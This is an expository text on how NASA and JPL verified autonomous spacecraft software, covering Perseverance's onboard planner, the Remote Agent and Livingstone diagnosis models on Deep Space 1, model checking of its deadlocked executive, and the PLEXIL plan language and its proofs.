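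### Fixing what happens at the boundary

Once a schedule exists, the plan controller checks about once a second whether execution still matches it. If the rover is idle and a later activity is ready, the controller can start it early. If an activity is due but its equipment is too cold or an earlier activity is still running, the controller delays it. If the delay grows too long, the controller withdraws the activity and leaves the scheduler to find another time. If an activity runs past the cutoff that operators set, the controller stops it and can run a clean-up sequence.

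Small delays don't require a new schedule. The scheduler runs again when:

- a new plan begins or the rover wakes up
- an activity fails, or the controller withdraws or stops it
- an activity ends much earlier or later than expected
- a timer expires, which happens hourly while the rover is awake

Making a schedule can take tens of seconds, and an activity due to start in that time could miss its slot. The software therefore reserves a short period, the commit window, in which the scheduler can't place new starts. The plan controller is responsible for activities already in that window. Another limit prevents the scheduler from running so often that other programs get too little processor time.

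For most problems, the planner's last resort is to leave an activity out. That is usually safe, because an idle rover can wait for instructions, but it can mean losing useful work over a small delay. If the motors are slightly colder than predicted, a longer warm-up may push a drive a few minutes past its latest start time, and the rover loses the drive. To reduce this risk, JPL's planning software on Earth adds a helper activity when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility (Chien, 2025, *Trusted AI on Mars*). The helper activity starts 20 minutes earlier so that heating begins sooner, which uses some extra energy.

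Operators also kept the old master sequence available, so if they lost confidence in the planner, they could return to a method that had worked on every previous rover. Because of this fallback, which few general-purpose systems have, the review didn't have to treat the planner as the only way to run the mission.

### Which limits had to do with checking

JPL's engineers say they left backtracking out of the planner because computing power was limited. Perseverance's processor runs at 133 MHz and is shared among about 90 software tasks, some of them critical. Reich and Chien note that a modern mobile phone has some 50 times its computing power. The aim was to keep each scheduling run under an estimated 30 seconds. In the planner's first year on Mars, a run took six seconds on average. The stated reason for the limit would largely disappear on a much faster computer. The fixed order probably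 had the side benefit of making testing easier, since testers could work out the expected schedule by following it.

JPL does give the effort of checking as a reason for some other limits. Its engineers built a model that predicted how long the next scheduling run would take, so that the commit window could shrink when a run was likely to be short. Reich and Chien say the gain wasn't worth the added complexity, including the extra verification and validation, and the rover flew with a fixed-length window. They also say estimates of verification and validation effort for different algorithms influenced the design more generally.

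Waldram lists features that JPL built but left switched off on Mars, including complex dependency formulas, preferred start times and a way to choose between several versions of an activity. The reasons varied, but in each case the benefit to operations didn't outweigh the effort, which included verification and validation, development work for operations and tests with the teams on the ground. Operators see simpler dependencies than the software can handle, so only part of what it can do is approved for use.

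Connell and colleagues report that ground software at first automatically added constraints to every plan. These kept activities in order, reduced overlap and limited how far start times could shift. Developing them took extra work, but JPL judged this worthwhile because the constraints helped build trust and let the team verify and validate the planner in phases.

### Testing against Martian conditions

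The planner can produce many different schedules, even though it follows one order within a run. Operators choose new priorities for each plan, so any of the 3,628,800 orders of ten activities could come up. The schedule also depends on how long activities take, whether they succeed, how warm the hardware is and how much energy remains. If each of ten activities can end early, on time or late, and can either succeed or fail, a single plan has 6<sup>10</sup> combinations, or more than 60 million, without counting differences in temperature or battery charge. Each time the rover reschedules, the number of possibilities grows.

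Earlier teams tested satellites' onboard planners mainly by running whole scenarios under varied conditions. Reich and Chien decided this wouldn't be enough for a rover, which is more complex, behaves less predictably and works in a more variable environment. Their team mostly tested one capability at a time, such as heating, dependencies or the handover from one plan to the next, and relied less on whole scenarios.

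Parjan and Gaines describe the test campaign for the first release, most of which took place in spring 2022. The team grouped related test cases into 32 verification activities, which together covered 154 requirements. A table linked every requirement to the activities that provided evidence for it, and often several activities tested the same requirement in different ways. Engineers tried out each test case in a lightweight simulator. They then did the official run, usually in a more detailed simulation that ran the real flight software several times faster than real time. Finally, they checked the results for unexplained behaviour and presented them to the test leads for approval. Some tests needed real flight computers, and others used a nearly identical rover on Earth.

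Reich and Chien later gave slightly different totals: 35 verification activities, 182 test cases, 139 requirements and guidance items passed, and 59 anomaly reports. A few hundred tests can't cover 60 million combinations, so the argument for the planner depends on whether the capabilities behave the same way in combination as they do in the tests.

The team had some evidence about combinations because the rover had already spent more than a year on Mars. They adapted plans that Perseverance had carried out between sols 100 and 600 (a sol is a Martian day) and simulated them with the planner in control. JPL had intended to run formal Monte Carlo tests, in which a computer varies the conditions at random over many runs. It dropped them because real flight data was available, though Reich and Chien say the tests would have been critical if the planner had been in charge from landing. Because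 the plans came from real days, they are better evidence about ordinary days than randomized tests would be, but weaker evidence about rare combinations of conditions, which may never have occurred in those 500 sols.

#### One dependency test

One test case used a chain of five activities, labelled A to E. A and B had no dependencies. C required A to have succeeded and B to have finished, whether B succeeded or not. D could run once C had finished, or if C was not scheduled at all. E depended on D in the same way.

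All five activities were in the schedule when the test began. While A was running, the test engineer sent a command that made it fail. The scheduler then dropped C, because one of C's two conditions could no longer be met. D and E stayed in the schedule, still eligible to run. If D had simply required C to finish, and E had required D to finish, A's failure would have removed C, D and E in turn.

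The wording of these two dependencies therefore prevents D and E from running before C when C is going to run, and it stops one failure from cancelling the rest of the day. The team chose this structure because the engineers who plan the rover's drives intended to use it. The test shows correct behaviour for this failure at this point in the chain. Other test cases made an activity run too long, left out commands that an activity needed or referred to an activity that wasn't in the plan.

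#### What the team did about the anomalies

The team resolved all 57 anomalies that the campaign found. It fixed some in software, and the engineer then repeated the test that had exposed the problem. For others, the team accepted a workaround, such as a new flight rule for operators. Several of the critical anomalies involved heating, which Gaines calls by far the most complicated part of the planner.

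A workaround leaves the flaw in the software and changes the operating envelope. The rover is safe because operators avoid the situation that triggers the flaw. This can be sensible when a fix might introduce new errors, but it returns a decision to people and adds to the rules that someone must check before each plan goes to Mars. Software updates also create work. When a new version of the flight software came out during the campaign, the team reran a large share of the tests and compared the results with the earlier ones.

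### Widening the envelope on Mars

JPL put the planner in control of the real rover in three stages between May and July 2023. The planner first ran the rover for about half an hour with dummy activities that moved no mechanisms. It then handled communication windows, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities. In the last stage it controlled the rover for a whole sol of real science and engineering work. Waldram explains that these trials were partly a check on whether results from the earlier testing in simulation carried over to the rover.

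In the first operational release, activities could grow or shrink and start earlier or later, but they had to stay in their planned order. Waldram compares this to an accordion. Once operators were used to it, JPL's highest priority apart from urgent fixes was to lift these restrictions. The second release allowed activities to change order within their constraints, drives to run longer if the battery permitted, and optional activities to run if there was time and energy. The final features that operators wanted were in use by May 2024. Adding freedom in stages let JPL test the next set of features while gaining experience with the previous set on Mars.

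By 25 September 2025 the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols, with 10,688 scheduling runs. Chien reports that operators had gone back to the master sequence only when the Sun blocked communication, although Moffi and colleagues also mention a return during a flight software update. By December 2025 the planner had passed 400 plans, 700 sols and 12,000 requested activities, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026). The rover was revising its schedule an average of 16 times a day. It was still driving in June 2026, when IFLScience (2026) reported that it had covered the distance of a marathon since landing.

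This record is strong evidence that the planner is useful, but on its own it sets only a loose upper limit on the risk of losing the rover. If the planner had a 1 in 234 chance of causing that loss on any given sol, and all sols were alike, the rover would still have a 5 per cent chance of surviving 700 sols. Nobody would accept that risk for a rover worth billions of dollars. Confidence that the true risk is much lower has to come from the tests, the proof that the scheduler finishes and the protective layers beneath it. Those layers also make the record harder to interpret, because they may have kept bad decisions from doing harm.

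The faults found in flight have been minor. Gaines counted five incident reports in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. In two of these cases the rover missed an activity, once because the scheduler failed to place it and once because an unusual way of starting a plan made the software reject the whole file. The planner has about 45,000 lines of code. It would contain four or five errors at the defect rate Chien cites for the space shuttle, and about 63 at the rate from the broader survey. Five reports in a year look good against these rates, but they include only the flaws that conditions on Mars happened to trigger.

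In a wider count up to early 2025, Waldram connects 25 of the mission's 159 incident reports with the new way of operating. None of them forced JPL to stop using the planner. Many of the problems arose on the ground, where people still had to manually check new scripts for preparing heating data.

Some surprises have come from the planner following its limits exactly. The battery charges while the rover sleeps, and operators had set a maximum charge of 99.999 per cent. To avoid exceeding this limit, the planner kept the rover's computer on to use up the surplus energy. These waking periods left the battery with less charge than the rover's ordinary method of shedding excess power would have.

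## Describing the spacecraft in a declarative model

Flight software needs a description of how the spacecraft works. Programmers usually mix that description into the code that issues commands, where it is hard to examine. The Remote Agent, which controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe in May 1999, kept it in declarative models that people and tools could read separately from that code. Its diagnosis engine, Livingstone, accepted only a narrow modelling language, which let researchers check its models automatically.

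### The Remote Agent's three parts

The Remote Agent flew on Deep Space 1, which NASA launched in October 1998 to try out new technologies. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) contrasts it with conventional flight software, in which programmers decide what should happen in each situation and write the instructions for it. Each part of the Remote Agent instead applied a general reasoning algorithm to a model of the spacecraft. Engineers on another mission could keep the algorithms and replace the models and some hints that keep the search fast.

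Operators gave the Remote Agent goals, such as spending an hour a day on navigation and running the ion engine for at most 12 hours. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to turn these into a schedule. It queried the navigation software for the asteroids to photograph and added the turns needed to point the camera. The executive broke each activity down into commands, and Livingstone diagnosed faults and suggested repairs.

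The three parts worked together to handle a fault that the team simulated in flight. False readings made the camera's power switch appear stuck on. The executive tried to turn the camera off, but Livingstone inferred from the readings that it was still on. After repeated attempts, Livingstone classified the switch as permanently stuck. The executive then abandoned the plan, put the spacecraft on standby and requested a new plan, in which the camera stayed on.

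The Remote Agent commanded only the ion engine, the camera, navigation, attitude control and some power switches. Conventional software ran everything else, and a single command from Earth or from the on-board fault protection could shut the Remote Agent down. The concurrency error in the executive cut the first run short, but a six-hour run on 21 May met the remaining objectives. Pecheur's account suggests a slightly earlier date for that run. Development took four years and cost $8 million.

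### How Livingstone describes a component

Brian Williams and Pandurang Nayak developed Livingstone at NASA's Ames Research Center. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) describes Livingstone's models, which give each component a set of modes. A valve, for example, can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. Each mode has constraints that hold while the component is in it. When the valve is closed, the flow in and the flow out are both zero.

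Transitions connect the modes. A healthy closed valve opens when it receives an open command, but it can also become stuck. The modeller gives each fault a probability and each command a penalty, so the engine can search for likely explanations and low-penalty repairs. Engineers then connect the components. For instance, a valve receives its commands through an electronic driver, so in the model, a command reaches the valve only if the driver is on.

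Deep Space 1's model had 57 components, including 12 power switches with seven modes each, 12 switch-position sensors, and eight thruster valves. Multiplying the number of modes of each component gives about 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> combinations. No programmer could write a response to each one, but the model stayed short because engineers described each type of component only once.

During flight, small programs called monitors convert sensor readings into categories such as low, nominal and high. Livingstone uses the model to predict which categories should follow each command. If the readings contradict the prediction, it searches for the most likely combination of modes that fits the readings. It then uses the same model to find the lowest-penalty commands that restore what the executive needs.

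### Two valves and no flow

Suppose fuel has to pass through valve A and then valve B. The executive commands both to open, but the sensor detects no flow. Each valve may be open, stuck open or stuck closed. (A healthy valve would have obeyed the command, so it can't simply be closed.) That makes nine combinations:

| | B open | B stuck open | B stuck closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A open** | Flow | Flow | No flow, one fault |
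| **A stuck open** | Flow | Flow | No flow, two faults |
| **A stuck closed** | No flow, one fault | No flow, two faults | No flow, two faults |

Five combinations explain the missing flow, and two of them involve only one fault. If each valve has a 1 in 100 chance of being stuck open and a 1 in 100 chance of being stuck closed, independently of the other valve, each of the two single-fault explanations has a probability of about 49 per cent. The other three have a combined probability of about 1.5 per cent.

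Livingstone can search the combinations without building the whole table. It starts with the most likely one, in which both valves are healthy and open, and finds that this contradicts the reading. It records a conflict, which is that A and B can't both be open, and from then on skips every combination in which they are. In a model with 55 other components, this one conflict applies whatever modes those components are in, so the search concentrates on the two valves.

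The engine can't tell from the flow alone which valve is stuck, but if the spacecraft has a second fuel line, opening it solves the problem in both cases. Deep Space 1's team simulated a similar fault, in which a thruster valve was stuck closed. Livingstone used the error in the spacecraft's orientation to narrow the fault down to a pair of valves. It then recommended switching to a different attitude-control mode, which would work whichever of the two was stuck.

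### Why the language is so limited

Researchers had traditionally described this kind of diagnosis in first-order logic, which can express general statements such as "every valve downstream of an empty tank has no flow". Muscettola and colleagues considered first-order logic wholly inappropriate for a practical system. No algorithm can decide in every case whether a set of first-order statements is consistent. An algorithm can eventually confirm any contradiction, but it may run forever if there is none. This is a particular problem for diagnosis, because the engine searches for modes that don't contradict the readings.

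Livingstone's modelling language translates into propositional logic, in which a model consists of a finite number of statements that are each true or false, such as "valve A is stuck closed" or "the flow is zero". An algorithm can always decide whether these statements are consistent, although the worst case takes exponential time. Livingstone avoids most of that work with a fast method called unit propagation. When the engine has ruled out all but one of the alternatives in a constraint, the remaining one must be true. For example, given the constraint "valve A is not closed, or the flow is zero" and the fact that valve A is closed, the engine can conclude that the flow is zero.

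Unit propagation can miss conclusions. It was enough for Livingstone because the models mostly ran from cause to effect with few feedback loops, and modellers could fill the gaps with a few extra statements. The engine's speed therefore depended on the structure of the models as well as on the logic. A model with many loops could be valid in the language and still lead to poor diagnoses.

The models also use qualitative values, such as zero, low or nominal flow, instead of measurements. Muscettola and colleagues say that simple deviations from nominal were more than adequate for diagnosing Deep Space 1, although some researchers had argued that qualitative equations were too general for practical use. Modellers didn't need exact equations, so they could work while engineers were still designing the hardware. If the designers switched to a more powerful thruster valve, "nominal thrust" would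 stand for a different number, but the model would stay the same. Qualitative values are also easy to express as true-or-false statements.

The stated reasons for these two limits are speed and easier modelling, not verification. But a model with finitely many modes and values also has finitely many states, which model checking requires.

### Translating the models for a model checker

Pecheur and Simmons write in *From Livingstone to SMV* that formal verification usually requires experts to build a model by hand, which is tedious. They wrote a program that translates Livingstone models into the language of SMV, the symbolic model checker described earlier. The translation is fairly direct because both languages describe components that take each step at the same time. Each component gets a variable for its mode, and each transition becomes a rule about the variable's next value. The hardest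 part was converting names between the two languages. The translator keeps a dictionary for this, which it can also use to translate SMV's error reports back into the engineers' terms.

The translator can generate several checks automatically:

- **Consistency:** no mode ever has two active transitions at once. Suppose a closed valve must open when it receives an open command, but must stay closed when the pressure is low. If both conditions hold, the model requires two different modes at the same time, and no next state is possible.
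- **Completeness:** every mode always has at least one active transition. If a modeller specifies what an open valve does when it receives a command but not what it does without one, the valve's next mode is left undetermined.
- **Reachability:** the component can get from its starting state to each of its modes. A mode that it can never reach usually points to a mistake elsewhere.

Engineers can add their own properties, such as "whenever the heater is on, the temperature is high". They write these in a notation similar to the one they use for the model, so they don't have to learn SMV.

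Simmons and colleagues applied the translator to the Deep Space 1 model, which had several thousand lines, and found several minor bugs that extensive testing had missed. They also checked models of the drive systems of an indoor and an outdoor mobile robot, which nobody had tested as thoroughly, and found significant errors, including contradictory transitions, missing transitions and modes that the robot could never enter. The translator therefore seems most valuable early in a project, before testers have found the serious mistakes. It can also replace some of the testing at that stage, because it needs only the model, not a working spacecraft.

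Engineers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center used the translator on their own model of a plant for making rocket propellant from the Martian atmosphere. They checked that the plant could reach its normal operating conditions and recover from failures. This model, described earlier, has about 10<sup>50</sup> states. All of them can be reached from the initial state in a few steps because Livingstone models describe what each component can do without prescribing a sequence of events.

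### What separating the model from the engine achieves

Pecheur compares the reasoning engine to a compiler. Programmers trust their compiler and concentrate on their own code. In the same way, the engine's designers could verify it once, perhaps with a theorem prover, and each mission could then concentrate on its model. Bernard and colleagues similarly argue that missions that reuse an engine can share the cost of verifying it.

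Separating the engine from the models makes it possible to verify the engine once, but the Remote Agent's team didn't verify their engines separately. Short of time, they designed their formal tests around the models and tested the engines only as a side effect. After the executive deadlocked in flight, they concluded that engines need thorough validation of their own, with formal methods where appropriate.

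Separating the model from the engine also helps the people who have to approve the system. Muscettola and colleagues report that spacecraft engineers kept asking how they could be sure the software would work and avoid unintended behaviour. Systems engineers must certify that the hardware and software meet the mission's requirements, and they usually understand the hardware better than search algorithms. A declarative model lets them check the facts about a valve, for example, without studying how the engine searches. For the planner, the Remote Agent's developers also separated the model from the hints that guided its search.

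The models were fairly stable. The team built the first versions before April 1997, and the diagnosis and executive models didn't change in the following year and a half. Of the 580 problem reports the project filed over two years, only 85 concerned Livingstone, compared with 233 for the planner. Bernard and colleagues attribute Livingstone's low number to mature technology and a task that hardly changed, so it isn't clear how much the modelling language helped.

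The project lost some of the benefit because the planner, the executive and Livingstone each had their own models, which separate teams worked on. Anyone who wanted to know how the Remote Agent operated the camera had to ask three people. Bernard and colleagues suggest organising future teams by subsystem, so that one team would be responsible for everything in the software about the camera. That would make contradictions between the models less likely, but a checker that examines only Livingstone's model still couldn't find any that remained.

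### Objections to relying on a checked model

A model may leave out the fault that actually occurs. Livingstone's developers therefore gave components an "unknown" failure mode, which has no constraints and so fits any behaviour. If the readings contradict every other mode of a valve, the engine can still conclude that the valve has failed. But the unknown mode gives little guidance on how to repair the valve, and the engine may never consider that mode if a listed fault also fits the readings.

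Suppose both valves in the earlier example are open and the flow sensor is broken. If the model assumes the sensor cannot fail, the engine finds the same five explanations as before, all of which wrongly include a stuck valve. If the model allows the sensor to fail, 14 of the 18 combinations fit the reading, and a broken sensor is one of three explanations with a single fault. Deep Space 1's model allowed for failures in its switch and current sensors for this reason. If the modellers had left these failures out, none of the translator's automatic checks would have detected the omission.

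Mahtab (2004), in *Automated Verification of Model-based Programs Under Uncertainty*, uses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to argue for software that works out a spacecraft's state from a model. Investigators think the lander was lost because its software misinterpreted unforeseen signals from its leg sensors as a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. Model-based software might have compared the signals with other evidence, such as altitude, but only if its model allowed the leg sensors to give false signals.

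Qualitative values can also hide important differences. A valve stuck half open and a valve stuck nine-tenths closed may both produce "low" flow. The spacecraft might make up for the first by running its engine twice as long, but the second would require ten times as long. Bernard and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't predict how well a spacecraft would perform with a failed thruster, but point out that the inference engine can identify the failed thruster just from the direction in which the spacecraft drifts. When the Remote Agent needed numbers, it got them from other software. For example, the planner got the duration of a turn from the attitude-control software.

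Keeping the thresholds in the monitors works well for diagnosis, but it moves part of the risk there too. If a monitor classifies a dangerously low pressure as nominal, Livingstone will reason correctly from a false input. A model checker won't find the mistake because the threshold isn't in the model.

The engine is complex software too. To save time, Livingstone stores earlier conclusions and reuses them when the readings change, and an error in that process could affect any diagnosis. NASA researchers were still trying to describe Livingstone formally, and Simmons and colleagues found it difficult to understand exactly how it works. Their translator therefore relied on an interpretation of the modelling language that might have differed from the engine's. Livingstone also changed after the flight, although engines are usually defended as having only a few well-studied algorithms and rarely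 changing. Developers rewrote it in another programming language and significantly improved both diagnosis and recovery, so a proof about the version that flew would not automatically have covered the new one.

A correct model and a correct engine can still produce a bad result. The engine's shortcuts can miss a solution, just as a planner's can, and Pecheur adds that the sensors may not provide enough information to identify a fault. Deep Space 1 had a related problem during its second run, when a message with an important reading was lost before it reached the Remote Agent. Livingstone's estimate of the ion engine's state then no longer matched the actual state, though the mismatch was harmless. The developers had known about this weakness. Resending the readings at regular intervals would have prevented the problem, but they had considered that beyond the scope of the experiment.

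Finding such problems requires testing the whole system. Mahtab describes Livingstone PathFinder, a tool that connects the real engine to a simulated spacecraft, runs commands and faults in many different orders, and reports when the diagnosis differs from the simulated state. Nelson and Pecheur present this tool alongside a later version of the translator in *Formal Verification for a Next-Generation Space Shuttle*. However, the simulator is usually another copy of Livingstone. If both copies use the same model, a fault missing from that model is missing from both, and the tool will report no difference.

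Mahtab's tool tests a model together with the program that sets the spacecraft's goals. It runs the real software and looks for the most likely ways to miss a goal within a given number of steps. Running the real software avoids the need to describe the engine formally, but the tool produces a list of likely failures, not a proof that there are no others.

### Choosing the level of detail

Modellers have to decide which components to include. Deep Space 1's team left out failures of the main power lines because they considered these failures too unlikely, and too catastrophic for a diagnosis to help. They included some switches that the Remote Agent never commanded, so that Livingstone could request an end to the experiment if the power system entered a state it wasn't designed to handle.

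The modeler next decides how many modes to give each component. A switch can stick because its driver has failed or because too much current has welded it shut. If the readings and the repair are the same in both cases, Livingstone's developers recommend a single "stuck" mode. They would add a second mode only if it changed how to repair the switch or operate the spacecraft.

A model is probably too coarse if one mode covers situations that need different responses. If a valve has a single "stuck" mode, for example, the engine can't choose between opening a second fuel line and shutting off a leak. Other warning signs are frequent "unknown" diagnoses in simulations and hardware that, when tested, violates a property the checker has confirmed.

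Too much detail causes different problems. If a modeller replaces "stuck" with eleven positions from fully closed to fully open, two valves have 121 combinations of stuck positions, and a simple flow sensor can't distinguish most of them. The checker slows down, and the model needs revising whenever the hardware changes. People may become reluctant to correct the model. Late in the Remote Agent project, even small changes to the models required laborious analysis and testing, because parts of a model could rest on conflicting assumptions that nobody had written down. In some cases the team left a known flaw in the model and added a flight rule to avoid the situation that triggered it.

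Modellers can test their choice of modes by comparing them in pairs. If two modes require the same response, they can usually be merged. If the responses differ, the model should keep both modes as long as the sensors can distinguish them, but if the sensors can't, merging the modes would only hide the problem. The spacecraft then needs another sensor, such as a pressure gauge between valves A and B, or a response that is safe in both cases.

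## Writing plans in a small, deterministic language

Livingstone's models could go almost directly into a model checker because their language was limited. But programmers wrote the Remote Agent's executive in Lisp, a general-purpose language, with extensions called the Executive Sequencing Language, and it ran many tasks at once. Researchers spent weeks rewriting part of it by hand before they could check that part, and an error in another part stopped the Remote Agent in flight. NASA later developed PLEXIL, a much smaller language in which a plan always responds to the same sequence of events in the same way.

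### How the Remote Agent's executive deadlocked

The executive's tasks could conflict, for example if one tried to turn a camera on while another tried to turn it off. So before a task changed anything, it had to lock the property it needed, such as "camera on", in a shared table. A background task called the daemon compared this table with a database of the spacecraft's actual condition. If a locked property was no longer true, the daemon interrupted the tasks that relied on it.

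*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues examined this part of the executive in April and May 1997 with SPIN, a model checker for concurrent programs. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to 500 lines in SPIN's modelling language. This was slow, largely because Lisp can express so much more. The models typically had between 3,000 and 200,000 states, and SPIN searched each in 20 seconds or less.

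The researchers checked two requirements. A task must release all its locks before it ends, and if a locked property stops being true, every task that depends on it must eventually end. Using SPIN, they found one error that violated the first requirement, three that violated the second, and a harmless one that made some code run twice. The first error occurred when the daemon interrupted a task that was about to release a lock. The programmers had protected all the surrounding code against interruption, but not the release itself.

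One of the other errors was in the daemon, which sleeps between checks until an event wakes it. Each kind of event has a counter, and the daemon goes to sleep only if the counters haven't changed since it last read them, so that it doesn't miss events that happened while it was busy. But an event can arrive after the daemon has compared the counters and before it falls asleep. The signal is then lost, and the daemon sleeps without responding to the event. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the comparison and the wait in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt.

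Two years later, the same pattern caused the deadlock in flight. This time two threads each waited for events that the other produced. Suppose both event counters stand at 7:

| Step | Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sees that B's counter is still 7 and decides to sleep | |
| 2 | | Signals its event, which raises its counter to 8 but wakes nobody, because A isn't asleep yet |
| 3 | | Sees that A's counter is still 7 and sleeps until A signals |
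| 4 | Acts on its earlier decision and sleeps until B signals | |

On the morning of 18 May 1999, operators noticed that the Remote Agent on Deep Space 1 hadn't shut down the ion engine on schedule. Two of its threads were deadlocked. Thread A had fallen asleep after thread B sent its signal, so neither could wake the other. If A had fallen asleep before the signal, it would have woken and both threads would have carried on. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the gap is so short that the deadlock hadn't occurred once in thousands of chances on the ground.

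The 1997 study couldn't have caught this error, because programmers wrote the faulty code after the study ended. The researchers were also evaluating model checking, and had neither the task nor the resources to check the whole executive. They had found the flaw in one place and proposed a fix, but the language still allowed programmers to write the same flaw elsewhere.

After the deadlock, the Remote Agent team challenged the researchers to find the error without being told where it was. The researchers received the code on a Friday. Some read through it and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled the code in Java. By Sunday morning, their checker had reported the deadlock. The test wasn't entirely blind, since they knew the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several recognised the pattern from 1997, but the checker confirmed their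 suspicion by demonstrating the failure.

### How PLEXIL runs a plan

Researchers at NASA and Carnegie Mellon University designed the Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL) so that different planners could send plans to the same executive. People can also write the plans. *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)* (Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues, 2006) describes an early version of the language.

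A plan is a tree of nodes. A command node sends a command to the spacecraft or rover, an assignment node changes a variable, and a list node groups other nodes. Conditions control when each node runs:

- The start condition determines when a node may begin.
- The end condition determines when it has done its work.
- The invariant condition must stay true while the node runs. If it becomes false, the node fails.

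Other conditions can repeat a node, skip it, cancel it or check the situation before and after it runs. Each condition is true, false or unknown. It may be unknown because a sensor hasn't reported yet, for instance. A node doesn't start while its start condition is unknown, and it fails if the check made just before it runs is unknown.

A node is always in one of seven states. It is inactive until its parent starts, then waiting until its own start condition is met. It then executes and may pass through a finishing state while its command or child nodes complete. If its invariant breaks, it passes through a failing state. When a run ends, the node enters a state called "iteration ended", then either waits to run again or becomes finished. The outcome is recorded separately, so a finished node may have succeeded, failed, been interrupted or never run.

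Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu, in *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL*, define how these states change. In a micro step, every node that can change state does so at the same moment, using the values from before the step. If one node sets x to y while another sets y to x, the two variables swap values. In most programming languages, one assignment would run first, leaving both variables equal. If two nodes try to write to the same variable, the one with the higher priority succeeds, and if their priorities are equal, neither does.

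A macro step begins with an outside event, such as a new sensor reading. The executive performs micro steps until no node can change, and only then takes the next event from its queue. Sensor readings stay fixed during a macro step, so two nodes that read the same sensor get the same value.

These rules remove the gap that caused the Remote Agent's deadlock. A node tests its condition and changes state in a single micro step, and an event that arrives in the meantime stays in the queue. Plans can still deadlock, for example if two nodes each wait for the other to finish. But such a plan gets stuck every time it receives the same sequence of events, so a test with that sequence will reveal the deadlock.

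### One drive and two orders of events

Estlin and colleagues illustrate PLEXIL with a rover that drives until it sees a target or runs out of time, and then takes a picture with one of two cameras. The following plan does something similar in simplified notation:

```
DriveToTarget:
  Variable: found = false
  End: CloseUp is finished or WideView is finished

  Drive:
    Command: start driving
    Invariant: tilt < 20 degrees
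    End: target in view or minutes >= 10

  Note:
    Start: Drive is finished
    Assignment: found = target in view

  Stop:
    Start: Drive is finished
    Command: stop

  CloseUp:
    Start: Stop is finished and found
    Command: take close-up picture

  WideView:
    Start: Stop is finished and not found
    Command: take wide picture
```

Suppose the target comes into view after seven minutes:

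1. Drive finishes. Note and Stop then start in the same micro step. Note sets "found" to true and Stop orders the rover to brake. No other node can change, so the macro step ends.
2. The rover reports that it has stopped. Stop finishes and CloseUp starts.
3. The camera reports that it has taken the picture. CloseUp finishes, which ends the plan, and the executive skips WideView.

Now suppose ten minutes pass first and the target appears a second later:

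1. Drive finishes at the ten-minute mark. Note sets "found" to false, and Stop orders the rover to brake.
2. The target comes into view while the rover is slowing down. Note has already finished, so "found" stays false.
3. The rover reports that it has stopped, and WideView takes a wide picture with the target in plain sight.

The plan gives the same result every time for each order of events, but the second result probably isn't what the scientists wanted. A better plan would look for the target again after the rover stopped. Determinism makes this mistake easy to reproduce, but someone still has to think to test that order. If the target appears at almost exactly ten minutes, either event could reach the queue first, and the language doesn't determine which.

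A small change of wording would cause a more serious mistake. If the rover tilts too far, Drive fails. A failed node still counts as finished, so Stop starts and the rover brakes. If the author had made Stop start when Drive has succeeded, rather than when it has finished, the plan would never send the stop command after a failure.

### What the proofs cover

Dowek and colleagues expressed the behaviour of individual nodes in 38 rules and built the micro and macro steps on top of them. They then proved several properties of the language in PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The development contains 172 lemmas.

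Their determinism theorem concerns a plan whose nodes and variables start in state π. Let Σ<sub>0</sub>, Σ<sub>1</sub>, Σ<sub>2</sub>, … be the states of the outside world at each macro step, and let Γ be the plan's own copy of those values. If n macro steps with this sequence can take the plan to Γ′ and π′, and also to Γ″ and π″, then Γ′ = Γ″ and π′ = π″, so there is only one possible result.

The theorem requires the whole sequence of outside values to be fixed. On a real mission nobody knows these values in advance, so the theorem is mainly useful in practice for replay. If the rover records its readings, engineers can feed them to a simulator and see the plan behave exactly as it did on the rover.

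Determinism also makes each test more informative. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a single test covers one of them. A test of a PLEXIL plan covers everything the plan can do in response to one sequence of events. Determinism doesn't reduce the number of possible event sequences, so testers still have to choose among them.

The other theorems are similar. If no outside events occur, a plan's behaviour depends only on its starting state. If the outside world doesn't change after a macro step, the plan doesn't change either. Two plans that share no names behave the same side by side as they do separately, but the proof needs an assumption about how the executive recognises events. When Dowek and colleagues published their work in 2007, the real executive used a shortcut that didn't obviously satisfy that assumption.

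A macro step in PLEXIL doesn't always end. Their counterexample sets x to 0 and then adds 1 for as long as x is at least 0, so the executive would perform micro steps forever and never take another event from its queue. The early specification by Estlin and colleagues listed "infinite loop" among the possible outcomes of a node, but no executive can recognise every such loop. With loops and whole-number variables, PLEXIL can express any computation, so no algorithm can decide for every plan whether it will ever send a given command. Determinism doesn't remove this limit, which also applies to ordinary programs without threads, and those are deterministic too.

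Dowek and colleagues show that changing PLEXIL's rules could guarantee that every macro step ends. The executive could perform only one micro step per macro step, or limit how often a node may repeat within a macro step. Both versions remain deterministic, but a macro step could end while the plan still had changes to make. To avoid stopping early, a team could instead keep PLEXIL's rules and allow only loops that have a fixed limit or wait for an outside event in each round.

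The proofs also apply to a mathematical description of PLEXIL, not to the executive's code, which could contain its own errors. They don't cover deadlines either. NASA's *PLEXIL Overview* (2021) explains that the language has no built-in concept of time and treats the clock as another outside reading.

*Analysis and testing of PLEXIL plans* (2014) reports two faults in the definition of the language that these theorems didn't rule out. One, in the definition of the if-then-else construct, could deadlock a plan, and the other could crash the executive. If-then-else is one of the extended language's convenient constructs, which a translator turns into simple nodes before the plan runs.

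### Checking individual plans

No tool can answer every question about every PLEXIL plan, so engineers check plans one at a time. Rocha, Cadavid and colleagues present a model checker for this, PLEXIL5, in *A Formal Interactive Verification Environment for the Plan Execution Interchange Language*. It can automatically generate checks from a plan's own conditions, and users can add properties such as "if Drive fails, Stop eventually starts". That property would expose the faulty wording in the rover example.

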